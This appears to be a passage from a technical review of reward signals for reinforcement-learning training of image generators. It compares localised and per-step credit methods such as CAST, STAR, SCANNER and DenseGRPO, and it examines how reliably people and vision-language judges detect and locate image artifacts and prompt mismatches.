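| Instructions | Gemini, real flaw | Gemini, harmless edit | Qwen, real flaw | Qwen, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
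| Simple | 53.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Separate aspects | 67.0% | 56.7% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Separate aspects with rubrics | 67.9% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 43.1% |

Asking about separate aspects made the scores change more often for both real flaws and harmless edits. The gap between the two stayed at around 10 points for Gemini and never rose above 14 for Qwen. Part of the apparent improvement arises because a change in any relevant aspect counts as a detection, so asking about more aspects makes a detection more likely.

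An unchanged score is a tie, which is less harmful in training than a wrong choice. Judges that write out a score have a limited set of values available, so ties are more likely. Averaging several runs, as Luo and colleagues do with EditScore, might separate some tied pairs, but Khan and colleagues didn't test that.

Direct comparison worked better. The judges failed to choose the original image over the flawed one in 32% to 36% of cases with simple instructions, and in 18% to 26% with separate aspects. These failures include verdicts that changed with the order of the images. But the judges also picked a favourite when they should have declared a tie. With separate aspects, they treated harmless edits as equal to the original only 11% to 19% of the time. A reward based on pairwise wins would therefore register more flaws, but it would also reward irrelevant differences.

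Most of these flaws are fairly easy to see once one knows the prompt, but anatomical errors can be much smaller. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 475 generated images with a visible artifact, including 119 they made by redrawing one part of a body in an otherwise unchanged picture. They then asked 20 vision-language models whether each of these images, and each of 356 real photographs, had an artifact.

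Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99.4% of the flawed images but also half of the photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 47.6% of the flawed images and GPT-5.4 only 4.6%, and neither flagged any photographs. People classified both kinds of image almost perfectly. Newer and larger models are therefore not automatically better at detecting artifacts, even when asked about them specifically.

However, yes/no answers may understate how useful a judge would be in training. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 2% for a normal hand and 10% for one with six fingers. It answers "no" both times and misses the flaw, but a reward based on the probability still puts the two images in the right order, which is all GRPO needs. ArtifactReward uses this kind of probability as its reward. It ordered 80% of Hong and colleagues' pairs correctly, even though its underlying model is older than Qwen3-VL-8B, both versions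 of which flagged less than 4% of the flawed images. *ArtifactLens* (2026) likewise argues that pretrained vision-language models can already detect artifacts, given better instructions and a few hundred labelled examples.

None of these tests quite reproduces the judge's task in GRPO, which is to rank many similar images from one generator. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) comes closer for image editing. Its 2,251 pairs come from editing models run with added noise, as in Flow-GRPO, and people chose the better result in each pair.

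Even a judge that does well on such pairs may do worse on images selected because it approved of them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) had a vision-language judge pick the best of 16 images from an untrained generator, then compared the picks with images from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Among the images that people considered wrong, three vision-language judges accepted far more of the picks than of the trained generator's images. One of the three was a larger model from the same family as the judge that made the picks, and another was from a different family. Selecting images with one judge evidently favoured mistakes that the others also missed, so agreement between judges is not good evidence that an image is free of errors.

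## Whether knowing the location improves training

Heatmaps and boxes usually come from a new judge, so a generator trained on them may improve only because that judge detects more faults. A test of whether location itself helps has to keep the judge and its findings the same and change only where in the image they take effect. Yu and Lu ran such a test as part of CAST, their method for training on prompt facts, and found that location gave a modest gain.

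### How CAST works

CAST builds each training prompt from a graph. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the graph has a node for the bicycles and one for the cows, each with its count and attributes, and a link for the spatial relation. Every item in the graph is a prompt fact. Each fact comes with a question for the judge and a record of which words in the prompt state it.

For each prompt, the generator makes 16 images in 50 steps each. CAST adds noise at only two neighbouring steps and trains only on those two. It picks them at random from the early steps, when the layout is still forming. These are the first 11 steps for FLUX.2-dev and the second to seventh for Qwen-Image-2512.

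The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then answers every question about every image. As in Soft-TIFA, the score $s_k^i$ is the probability it gives to the right answer for fact $k$ in image $i$. CAST turns each fact's scores into separate advantages:

$$A_k^i = \frac{s_k^i - \text{mean}_j\, s_k^j}{\text{std}_j\, s_k^j}$$

To find where each fact belongs, CAST runs the judge again with the image as input and the prompt supplied as if it were the judge's own answer, a technique called teacher forcing. The judge's attention weights show how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. CAST averages these weights over the words that state a fact and scales the resulting map, $w_k^i(p)$, to have a mean of 1 over all patches $p$. It then adds up the facts:

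$$M^i(p) = \sum_k A_k^i\, w_k^i(p)$$

The result is a signed map of the image. Training makes the step more likely at patches where the map is positive and less likely at patches where it is negative. CAST limits the map's values to the range −5 to 5 and gives each patch its own probability ratio.

Suppose the prompt for the woman on the bridge has two facts, the red hat and the wave, and the group has four images. The first image shows a red hat but no wave, the second shows a wave but a blue hat, the third gets both facts right, and the fourth gets both wrong. If the judge gives 0.9 to each correct fact and 0.1 to each wrong one, the images' average scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. With one overall reward, the first two images have an advantage of 0 because their scores equal the group average, so they contribute nothing to training.

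Separate advantages don't solve this on their own. The first image gets +1 for the hat and −1 for the wave, and these cancel when added. But suppose the hat's map has a value of 5 at the hat and 0.5 at the arm, while the wave's map has 0.2 at the hat and 4 at the arm. Multiplying each map by its advantage and adding the results gives +4.8 at the hat and −3.5 at the arm, so training can encourage the hat and discourage the arm.

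The maps may be crude. CAST takes them from the judge's first layer, before the judge has combined each word with its neighbours. The word "three" in "three plastic cows" therefore can't by itself direct attention to the cows. If the cows are missing altogether, their map must still average 1, so the blame falls on some other part of the picture. Yu and Lu don't measure how often the maps cover the right object, so the evidence for them comes from the training results.

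### What the ablation isolates

Yu and Lu trained five versions of FLUX.2-dev with the same judge, prompts, noisy steps and number of images. Before this training, the model scored 83.16 on GenEval 2 and 52.84 on Qwen-Image-Bench, a separate test of overall image quality.

| Advantage | Map | GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole image | None | 84.54 | 52.73 |
| One for the whole image | All facts combined | 84.91 | 53.06 |
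| One per fact | None | 85.12 | 52.98 |
| One per fact | Shuffled between facts | 85.00 | 52.89 |
| One per fact | Matched to each fact | 85.95 | 53.44 |

Giving each fact its own advantage, without maps, adds 0.58 points on GenEval 2. This gain can't come from location, because the update is still uniform across the image. It probably comes from weighting the facts more equally. In an average, a count whose score varies between 0.1 and 0.9 outweighs a colour whose score varies between 0.8 and 0.9. Separate advantages put both on the same scale. The sum of several advantages also tends to be larger than a single advantage, which makes the drift penalty relatively weaker.

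Applying a single advantage through a combined attention map adds 0.37. This concentrates the update on the things mentioned in the prompt, but it can't reward a hat and penalise an arm in the same image.

The cleanest test is the run with shuffled maps, where the hat's advantage might go to the arm and the arm's to the hat. Only the pairing of advantages with maps changes; the judge's answers, the advantages and the method of drawing the maps are the same as in CAST. Training with shuffled maps scores about the same as training without maps, while training with matched maps scores 0.95 higher. Each fact's advantage therefore has to go to the right place, and uneven updates alone are not enough.

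Knowing the location improves CAST's training, but less than the choice of reward does. CAST scores 2.79 points higher than the untrained model. Training on the checklist accounts for 1.38 of those points, separate advantages for 0.58 and matched maps for 0.83.

These scores are averages over four sets of test images from each trained model, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.16. Chance in generating the images is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.95. But Yu and Lu trained each version only once, so the scores don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

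### Equal budgets and hard prompts

CAST and Flow-GRPO each used 2,048 training images and 128 updates. On FLUX.2-dev, CAST took 32.9 GPU hours, and Flow-GRPO with the summed checklist took 32.4. In a simpler approach, Yu and Lu made 64 images per prompt and trained on the three that the judge scored highest. This took 65,536 images and about 750 GPU hours, and reached only 83.93 on GenEval 2.

The next table compares CAST with Flow-GRPO on both generators, using the same checklist scores.

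| Generator and training | GenEval 2 | Counts | Positions | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, untrained | 83.16 | 66.15 | 73.29 | 52.84 |
| FLUX.2-dev, Flow-GRPO | 84.54 | 68.39 | 74.98 | 52.73 |
| FLUX.2-dev, CAST | 85.95 | 70.85 | 76.90 | 53.44 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, untrained | 78.02 | 67.14 | 59.60 | 50.68 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, Flow-GRPO | 79.59 | 70.48 | 58.59 | 50.70 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, CAST | 80.81 | 72.35 | 60.45 | 51.32 |

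Yu and Lu emphasise a set of 50 hard prompts from GenEval 2. They generated 64 images for each GenEval 2 prompt with the untrained FLUX.2-dev, kept the 100 prompts with the most variable scores, and then selected the 50 of those with the lowest average scores. On these prompts, CAST's gain over the untrained model was 1.93 times as large as Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times as large for Qwen-Image-2512.

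On the full test, the same ratios are 2.02 and 1.78. The advantage for FLUX.2-dev is about the same on hard prompts as on all prompts, while the 3.07 for Qwen-Image-2512 depends on the subset. With only 50 prompts, the untrained model's score varied by about 1.6 points between sets of images, and that much noise can easily change a ratio of two small gains. A fairer summary is that the gain is about twice Flow-GRPO's.

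CAST barely improved Qwen-Image-2512 on positions. This may be because a relation such as "in front of" has no obvious location. It depends on two objects, and either could be in the wrong place.

A more serious limitation is that Qwen3-VL-8B supplies the training scores, draws the maps and grades GenEval 2. A generator could therefore raise its score by exploiting that model's mistakes. This problem affects every run in the ablation, but it may be worse for runs that use the maps, which show where the judge's attention falls and might make its mistakes easier to exploit. CAST gained about 0.6 points on Qwen-Image-Bench with both generators, which is evidence against this explanation. Having a different model answer the GenEval 2 questions would be a more direct check.

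CAST also checks only what the prompt requests. It wouldn't check for an artifact such as a sixth finger, so its success doesn't show that locating artifacts helps.

### Spreading one overall score over the image

Some methods use location without detecting any errors. *Focus-N-Fix*, a forerunner of these methods, trained on an overall score and used a heatmap only to restrict where the picture could change. Its single heatmap couldn't distinguish one fault from another, whereas CAST has a map for each fact. Two newer methods don't use a map of faults.

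Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, take their maps from the generator. While it draws, its own attention links parts of the image to words in the prompt. STAR averages this attention over the important words at each step $t$ and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, giving a map $H_t^i(p)$. The advantage at each position is then

$$A_t^i(p) = A^i\,\big[1 + (\lambda - 1)\,H_t^i(p)\big]$$

where $A^i$ is the ordinary advantage of image $i$ and $\lambda$ is the largest multiplier. The multiplier is always positive, so every part of a good picture still gets encouragement. If the woman's hat is blue in an otherwise good picture, STAR encourages the blue hat more strongly than the sky. The method depends on averages over many groups, as Flow-GRPO does, but gives less weight to areas that have little to do with the prompt.

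Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval with STAR, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Most of the improvement came from giving each object the right attributes, where the score rose from 0.86 to 0.94. Both methods used the same reward, and training with STAR took less than 2% longer.

However, the multiplier never falls below 1, so STAR also makes the average advantage larger. Shen and colleagues don't compare STAR with a uniform increase of the same size or with shuffled maps. They found that attention from the early, middle or late layers of the generator gave similar results, so the exact map may not matter much. A single map for all the words also worked as well as separate maps for the different parts of the prompt. This doesn't conflict with CAST's results, because separate maps add little when every part of the prompt shares the same advantage.

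Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, use the judge's sensitivity instead. They calculate how much the reward would respond to a small change at each position:

$$G(p) = \big\|\nabla_{x_0(p)} R\big\| \qquad\qquad S(p) = \text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{G(p) - \text{median}(G)}{\tau\,\text{MAD}(G)}\right)$$

The advantage at each position is $A^i S^i(p)$, where the weight $S^i(p)$ is lowest in the most sensitive areas. Yang and colleagues chose this weighting because they found that the largest gradients often fell on background areas unrelated to the prompt.

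The map is close to an on–off mask at their best setting, $\tau = 0.1$, although they describe it as smooth. A position half a MAD above the median keeps less than 1% of the advantage, while a position half a MAD below it keeps more than 99%. They tested no larger value of $\tau$, so a smoother map might do better.

GenEval's object detector doesn't provide a usable gradient, so when GenEval is the reward, the map comes from PickScore and ImageReward instead. The map therefore shows what affects those two scorers, which are poor at judging spatial relations, rather than what made the image pass or fail GenEval.

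Yang and colleagues' model reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, while their Flow-GRPO run scored 0.69 after 2,000 steps and 0.92 after 4,800. But in their ablation, most of the speedup came from using a separate probability ratio for each patch, much as in BoxFlow-GRPO. Adding the map hardly affected the speed, though it improved the final score somewhat.

The same change may explain part of CAST's lead over Flow-GRPO. The first row of CAST's ablation has exactly the same scores as the Flow-GRPO run, which may have used one ratio for the whole image. The change wouldn't explain the difference between shuffled and matched maps, since both versions work patch by patch.

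### Scoring regions and words separately

*SpatialFlow-GRPO* gives different parts of an edited image their own rewards. Its judge, SFReward, draws a labelled box around each edited area, scores how well each edit succeeded, and scores the background for being left alone. It learned to do this from 14,276 edited images on which experts had marked the regions and Gemini 3 Pro had scored them. The reward for region $r$ of image $i$ is

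$$R_{i,r} = \frac{\sqrt{E_{i,r}\,Q_i}}{C}$$

where $E_{i,r}$ is the score for that edit, $Q_i$ is the visual quality of the whole image and $C$ is a constant. The method compares regions that have the same label, such as "tree", across the 12 images made for one instruction. It then mixes the regional advantage with an overall one:

$$A_{i,r}^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,A_i^{\text{overall}} + \alpha\,A_{i,r}$$

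The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first 500 of 2,000 training steps. The method locates failed edits but not artifacts. $Q_i$ covers the whole picture, so an artifact in the tree also lowers the reward for a well-edited shirt.

The matched baseline is Flow-GRPO with SFReward's overall score. On GEdit-Bench, the editor OmniGen2 improved from 6.42 to 6.99 with the baseline and to 7.29 with regional rewards. On 500 instructions that each combined two to five edits, it improved from 6.41 to 7.52 with the baseline and to 8.11 with regional rewards. FLUX.2-klein-4B improved much less, from 6.58 to 6.73 with the baseline and 6.80 with regional rewards on GEdit-Bench, and from 7.85 to 7.97 and 8.04 on the multi-edit instructions.

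The ablation on OmniGen2 gives a less favourable picture of location. The third column shows the gain on GEdit-Bench over the untrained model.

| Advantage | Weight of each region | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall only | – | 0.57 |
| Regional only | By area | 0.50 |
| Half overall, half regional | By area | 0.62 |
| Regional half phased in | By area | 0.65 |
| Regional half phased in | Equal | 0.75 |
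| Regional half phased in | Area to the power 0.7 | 0.87 |

Regional advantages alone did slightly worse than one overall advantage. Mixing the two helped a little, but the largest improvement came from giving small regions more weight than their area would justify. With this weighting, a power of 0.7 gave a gain of 0.87, but powers of 0.5 and 0.9 gave only 0.68 and 0.67. There is no obvious reason for such a sharp peak, so luck probably accounts for some of the 0.87.

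Regional scores may also contain findings that the overall score misses. To separate this from the benefit of location, one could average the regional scores into a single reward and train with that. Hu and colleagues ran such a test for lettering. In SCANNER, their training method, each requested word $m$ covers the positions $\Omega_{i,m}$ in image $i$, and the local advantages are

$$A_{i,m} = \frac{r_{i,m} - \text{mean}_j\,r_{j,m}}{\text{std}_j\,r_{j,m}} \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{local}}(p) = \frac{\lambda N}{|\mathcal{M}_i|}\sum_{m:\,p\in\Omega_{i,m}} \frac{A_{i,m}}{|\Omega_{i,m}|}$$

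Here $r_{i,m}$ is the reward for the word's spelling and letter shapes, $N$ is the number of positions in the image, $|\mathcal{M}_i|$ is the number of words with a known position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Dividing by $|\Omega_{i,m}|$ gives small and large lettering the same total weight.

The table shows results for Qwen-Image-2512. All four versions used the same judge, TextDART. Edit distance counts the changes needed to correct the lettering, so lower is better.

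| Reward and advantage | English words correct | Edit distance, English | Edit distance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all the text | 84.6% | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Word scores averaged into one reward | 86.7% | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| Local advantages only | 85.7% | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| Overall advantage first, then local | 87.8% | 13.4 | 8.6 |

Averaging the word scores, without using their locations in the update, gives about two thirds of the improvement in English words correct, which is more than purely local advantages give. On edit distance, averaging makes the results slightly worse, while local advantages improve them in both languages. Full SCANNER is best in every column. Because it also changes the clipping and the drift penalty, comparing it with the averaged reward isolates the effect of location less cleanly than CAST's shuffled maps do, but the results agree.

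### The same position in different images

Hu and colleagues object to comparing images position by position, as DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO do. A hand in one image may be at the same coordinates as open sky in another. A hand can go wrong in far more ways than sky can, so even a fairly good hand could score worse than the sky. The generator might then learn to hide hands or leave them out instead of drawing them better.

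SCANNER's ablation supports the objection. When it normalised rewards at fixed positions, the evaluation score oscillated during training. Comparing each word with the same word elsewhere gave the best final result. CAST and *SpatialFlow-GRPO* avoid the problem similarly. They compare matching facts or labels, then apply the advantage to each image's own layout.

This works only when the images have matching parts. If a label appears in just one image of the group, *SpatialFlow-GRPO* uses the overall advantage for that region. If a requested word is missing, SCANNER gives it a reward of 0 and can use the other images to infer where it should have been. Artifacts are harder to handle because, while a judge could compare hands with hands, a smear on a wall or a third arm may have no counterpart in the other images.

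A possible defence of BoxFlow-GRPO is that a flaw doesn't need a counterpart in the other images, because the penalty depends on the flaw and those images mainly supply a baseline with no flaw at that position. This is reasonable for rare defects such as the smear, but less so for hands, where flaws are common and the comparison also affects whether the generator draws hands at all.

### Every part affects every other

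A local advantage also affects other parts of the image. The probability of a generation step can be separated by position, but the network predicts each position from the whole noisy picture, as Yu and Lu acknowledge. Noise near the bridge might have led the network to draw the arm badly, in which case attributing the error to the arm's position misses the cause. Changing the weights to fix the arm can also alter the sky.

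The comparison with shuffled maps partly answers this objection. If the connections between positions made location meaningless, shuffling the maps among the facts would make no difference. The 0.95-point difference suggests that an object's final position is a useful but imperfect guide to where training should act. Hu and colleagues address unwanted changes by penalising drift more strongly in the background than in the lettering.

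### Early steps and the timing of credit

Regions are also hard to define early in generation, because a box around the finished hat gives little information about a step when the picture was still mostly noise. SCANNER shifts from the overall advantage to local ones based on noise. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this worked better than a fixed mixture or a linear change.

CAST does almost the opposite, applying maps from the finished image only to early steps. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because every step in CAST after the two noisy ones is deterministic. The state after those two steps therefore determines the finished layout, and no later noise can move the hat. STAR solves the problem differently, by reading the generator's attention afresh at every step instead of using a box from the finished picture.

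Deciding which steps deserve credit is a different problem from deciding which parts of the image do. Deng and colleagues address it with DenseGRPO. From each noisy state, they complete the image without adding further noise and have the judge score the result, $R_t^i$. The reward for a step is the change in that score:

$$\Delta R_t^i = R_{t-1}^i - R_t^i$$

Suppose completing the picture of the woman from four successive states would give scores of 0.70, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.82. The three steps between those states then have rewards of +0.08, −0.03 and +0.07. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage, while DenseGRPO compares each one with the corresponding step in the other images. DenseGRPO also adjusts how much noise is added at each step, because with the usual setting nearly every image got worse at some of the late steps.

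*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) shows why crediting individual steps matters by comparing two images generated from the same prompt. Both end with a PickScore of about 0.90, but one image's score falls early and recovers, while the other's drops sharply later. Flow-GRPO would reinforce the good and bad steps of both almost equally.

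The two groups disagree about how carefully to estimate the intermediate scores. Savani and colleagues estimated the finished image in a single jump from each state, and found that this trained the generator faster than Flow-GRPO. Deng and colleagues found that single-jump estimates did worse than Flow-GRPO, probably because judges are unreliable on such rough images. Completing every remaining generation step gave the best results, but raised the time for 20 training steps from 11 to 19 GPU hours.

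Researchers can measure a step's contribution more directly than a region's. TreeGRPO, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, branches several images from the same partly finished state. Because the images are identical up to the branch, differences in reward mainly reflect what happened afterwards. Spatial methods have no such control and must rely on attention, gradients or boxes drawn by a judge.

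DenseGRPO and STAR both trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same three tasks with similar settings. The Flow-GRPO figures below are the ones Deng and colleagues list.

| Method | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 0.95 | 24.64 |
| STAR | 0.976 | 0.976 | 23.60 |

STAR did better on lettering, which occupies a small part of the image, and DenseGRPO did much better on PickScore, which depends on the whole picture. This is what one would expect from the two kinds of credit, although the runs may have differed in length. Despite its higher PickScore, DenseGRPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO on DeQA, a measure of image quality (4.06 against 4.22).

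DenseGRPO still applies one advantage to the entire image at each step. If a step improves the bridge but fuses two of the woman's fingers, and the overall score rises, training encourages both changes.

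## How reliably people and models report errors

BoxFlow-GRPO lowers the reward wherever its detector draws a box, so it doesn't penalise faults the detector misses, and it wrongly penalises well-drawn areas the detector flags. The detector was trained on boxes drawn by people, who make both kinds of mistake too. Zhang and colleagues measured these human errors on SDG-30K, the set of about 30,000 annotated images used in their method. They had 16 people who had not worked on the original annotations mark the 1,151 test images again.

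### Where two people draw their boxes

Comparing two sets of boxes requires a rule for when two boxes match. The usual measure is their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size have an overlap of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Suppose one person draws a tight box around the six-fingered hand and another includes the wrist, making the box 1.5 times as wide and as tall. The overlap is then 1/2.25, or 0.44, so the boxes don't match at a threshold of 0.5, even though both people noticed the same extra finger.

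Each box can match only one other box of the same type, artifact or mismatch. The agreement is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{G+P}$$

where $M$ is the number of matched pairs, $G$ the number of original boxes and $P$ the number of new ones. If the original annotator drew three artifact boxes, the new one drew two, and one pair matches, $F_1$ is 2/5, or 0.4. The formula balances precision, the share of new boxes that match an original, against recall, the share of originals that a new box matches.

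When a match required half overlap, the new annotators' boxes had an $F_1$ of only 0.278 for artifacts and 0.409 for mismatches. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised these to 0.462 and 0.563, so part of the disagreement was about where a fault ends. But even then, fewer than half of the artifact boxes matched, so people must also have marked different flaws. The rules allowed some of this disagreement, because annotators could merge several small flaws into one box. If one person draws a single box around both hands and another boxes each hand separately, at most one pair of boxes can match. Artifact boxes are also about a tenth the size of mismatch boxes, so a small difference in drawing reduces their overlap more.

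People agreed much better on whether an image had an artifact than on where it was. When each image is labelled only yes or no, the $F_1$ is 0.792, and the new annotators marked nothing in 77.4% of the images in which the original annotators had found no artifact. If one person marks a hand and another marks a warped railing, they agree that the image is flawed even though their boxes don't overlap. That may be enough for a judge that returns one number, but a local penalty depends on where the boxes are.

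The score of 0.792 is less impressive than it looks because artifacts are common. About 58.6% of the images in SDG-30K have one, and if the test images have the same proportion, flagging every image would score 0.74. On the same assumption, the new annotators found an artifact in about 76% of the images where the original annotators had found one.

### Finding faults and leaving clean images alone

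Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of their own detector, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. "Left alone" is the percentage of images without that type of fault in which the model or person reported none.

| Source of the report | Artifacts: image $F_1$ | Artifacts: left alone | Artifacts: box $F_1$ | Mismatches: image $F_1$ | Mismatches: left alone | Mismatches: box $F_1$ |
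|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.736 | 11.8% | 0.035 | 0.654 | 51.3% | 0.292 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.733 | 7.6% | 0.200 | 0.696 | 67.2% | 0.307 |
| Detector, before | 0.776 | 69.7% | 0.255 | 0.636 | 79.9% | 0.376 |
| Detector, after | 0.772 | 56.0% | 0.263 | 0.675 | 73.2% | 0.387 |
| People | 0.792 | 77.4% | 0.278 | 0.712 | 81.8% | 0.409 |

GPT-5.4 reported artifacts in 88.2% of the images that had none, and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.4%. Their image $F_1$ for artifacts is fairly high, but flagging every image would score about the same. They did better on mismatches, where flagging every image would score about 0.57, presumably because the prompt gives them something definite to check.

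Reinforcement learning improved the detector's boxes slightly but made it much more prone to false alarms. The share of artifact-free images in which it reported no artifacts fell from 69.7% to 56.0%, probably because the reward penalises reporting nothing on a flawed image more than a false alarm on a clean one. BoxFlow-GRPO uses the detector trained with reinforcement learning. The earlier version might be better for training a generator, but Zhang and colleagues report no run with it.

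A version of the detector that skips the written reasoning scored 0.288 on artifact boxes, above the 0.278 for people, so the human result is not an upper bound for locating faults, as the paper describes it. This doesn't show that the detector locates flaws better than people do, because it trained on nearly 29,000 images from the original annotation project and could have learned that project's conventions, such as how tightly to draw a box. The 16 newcomers had less chance to learn them.

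#### The same model with a different question

GPT-5.4 did the opposite on *SalArt-VQA*, where Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that it flagged only 4.6% of flawed images and no real photographs. The instructions for SDG-30K list common flaws and ask for a box around every issue, whereas *SalArt-VQA* asks for a yes or no on whether the image contains one salient artifact. The clean images also differ. SDG-30K uses generated pictures in which annotators found nothing wrong, while *SalArt-VQA* uses real photographs. A model's tendency to report errors evidently depends heavily on the question, so neither figure is a fixed property of GPT-5.4.

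*SalArt-VQA* also shows that a model can correctly say an image is flawed, but for the wrong reason. In follow-up questions, the model chooses which part of the image is flawed, which of four boxes contains the flaw and which description fits it. Each of these questions includes "none of these" as an option. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly all the flawed images but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3% of them. The next best model did so for 33.3%.

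The researchers also asked about each generated picture as it was before they added a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "none of these" to all three follow-up questions for 0.8% of these pictures, compared with 96.3% of real photographs. When the researchers sent the question about the description without an image, Claude answered as if it had seen one 67.9% of the time, while GPT-5.4 always chose the option stating that there was no image.

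Other tests give conflicting results. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), general models drew mostly imprecise boxes, and for most of the seven kinds of artifact they were no better than chance at telling whether an image had one. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), however, several open models were better than individual experts at detecting low-level artifacts, though individual experts are a modest standard given how much two careful annotators can differ.

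Another way to test error reports is to use them for repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave their detector's boxes and descriptions to the image editor GPT-Image-1.5, then had two people compare the results with edits based on the prompt alone. Over 873 images, people preferred the detector-guided edit 10.3% of the time and the prompt-only edit 2.8% of the time, and saw no difference in 86.9% of cases. The reports were therefore accurate enough to help, but with such a capable editor they helped only occasionally.

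### How serious each error is

BoxFlow-GRPO also scales each penalty by the defect's importance, which the detector learned from scores by Gemini 3 Pro. To check those scores, two people rated 250 boxes each on the same five-level scale without seeing Gemini's scores. They chose the same level as Gemini for 64.8% of the boxes and came within one level for 97.2%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement because most of the scores lie between 30 and 80. That range covers only three neighbouring levels, so answering "moderate" every time would nearly always come within one level. The rank correlation of 0.786 is better evidence that Gemini puts defects in roughly the order people would.

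No box was rated by two people, so the check doesn't show how well people agree with each other about importance. Gemini's importance scores when it looked for artifacts on its own differed by an average of 17.6 points from its scores when it was shown the human boxes. Some of that difference may come from scoring different regions, because the new boxes only had to overlap the old ones by a tenth.

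### Heatmaps and average error

Heatmaps have no separate boxes to match, so the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the predicted brightness and the brightness in the human map. The table shows results on the RichHF-18K test images for the model that Liang and colleagues trained and for Guo and colleagues' ImageDoctor. The correlations cover only images in which people marked a fault.

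| Judge | Artifacts: error | Artifacts: correlation | Mismatches: error | Mismatches: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K model | 0.00920 | 0.556 | 0.00304 | 0.212 |
| ImageDoctor | 0.00891 | 0.571 | 0.00299 | 0.225 |

Judging by the correlations, both models are better at artifacts than at mismatches. Their average error is about a third as large for mismatches, but that measure is misleading here. Most of a human heatmap is black, so a model can achieve a small error by predicting black everywhere.

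Suppose all three annotators mark the six-fingered hand at the same point in a square image. Each mark becomes a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, which covers $\pi/400$ (0.79%) of the image. An all-black prediction is wrong by 1 inside the disc and by 0 elsewhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0079. That is lower than ImageDoctor's average for artifacts, although the prediction missed the only fault in the image. If only one of the three annotators marked the hand, the disc has brightness 1/3 and the error of the all-black prediction falls to 0.0009.

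Liang and colleagues were aware of this problem, so they reported the error separately for images with no marked fault (69 of the 995 images for artifacts and 144 for mismatches) and added measures such as correlation for the rest. They suspect that the mismatch maps were weaker because the mismatch annotations were noisier. Their model was also weak at identifying which words in a prompt the image failed to match. It found 34.1% of the words that people had flagged, and 61.3% of the words it flagged had also been flagged by people.

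#### A transfer test

Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with ImageDoctor on RichHF-18K. Only ImageDoctor had been trained on that dataset. They counted a heatmap as a report of a fault if its brightness passed a threshold. The last row is calculated from the numbers of images with and without marked faults.

| Judge | Artifacts found | Artifact $F_1$ | Mismatches found | Mismatch $F_1$ |
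|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageDoctor, threshold 0.10 | 93.9% | 0.952 | 14.3% | 0.250 |
| ImageDoctor, threshold 0.33 | 76.2% | 0.856 | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Box detector | 69.8% | 0.812 | 50.0% | 0.655 |
| Flagging every image | 100% | 0.964 | 100% | 0.922 |

ImageDoctor finds most artifacts but few mismatches, while the box detector finds half the mismatches. Neither achieves a higher $F_1$ than flagging every image would, because 93% of these images have at least one artifact marked and 86% have at least one mismatch marked. $F_1$ is therefore of little use here, and the share of faults found is more informative.

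Zhang and colleagues take the missed mismatches as evidence against heatmaps as a format. But ImageDoctor does detect many mismatches, since its score for how well an image matches its prompt has a correlation of 0.808 with people's scores. It seems to have trouble locating them. Training on squared error rewards a faint or black map when the location is uncertain, and a faint map stays below the threshold. The woman's blue hat would still lower the overall score, but the local penalty for it would be very small.

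### Judging the same image more than once

A judge that misses the sixth finger every time has a bias, while one that misses it every other time is noisy. Averaging several runs reduces only the noise. *RAR^2* (2026), which filters rubric criteria by how consistently a judge marks them, separates noise from real differences between outputs. If $q_i$ is the probability that the judge passes output $i$ on a criterion, and $\bar v_i$ is the average of $K$ verdicts, the variance across outputs is

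$$\text{Var}(\bar v_i) = \text{Var}(q_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{E}\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big]$$

The first term is the real difference between outputs and the second is noise. A single verdict per output isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose the judge is so unsure about hands that it passes each image in a group half the time. The images all have the same $q_i$, but a single run will typically pass about half of them and fail the rest, and GRPO will turn those verdicts into advantages of about +1 and −1.

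Models' overall judgements can also change when the same comparison is repeated. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six models compare 210 pairs of differently processed versions of the same photographs, three times each. The choice of the better image overall varied between runs in 1.3% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.6% for GPT-5.2, 10.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.0% for InternVL-3.5. Answers to narrower questions were often more consistent. Gemini's choice of the image with more contrast varied in only 2.5% of cases, though InternVL's varied in 17.8%.

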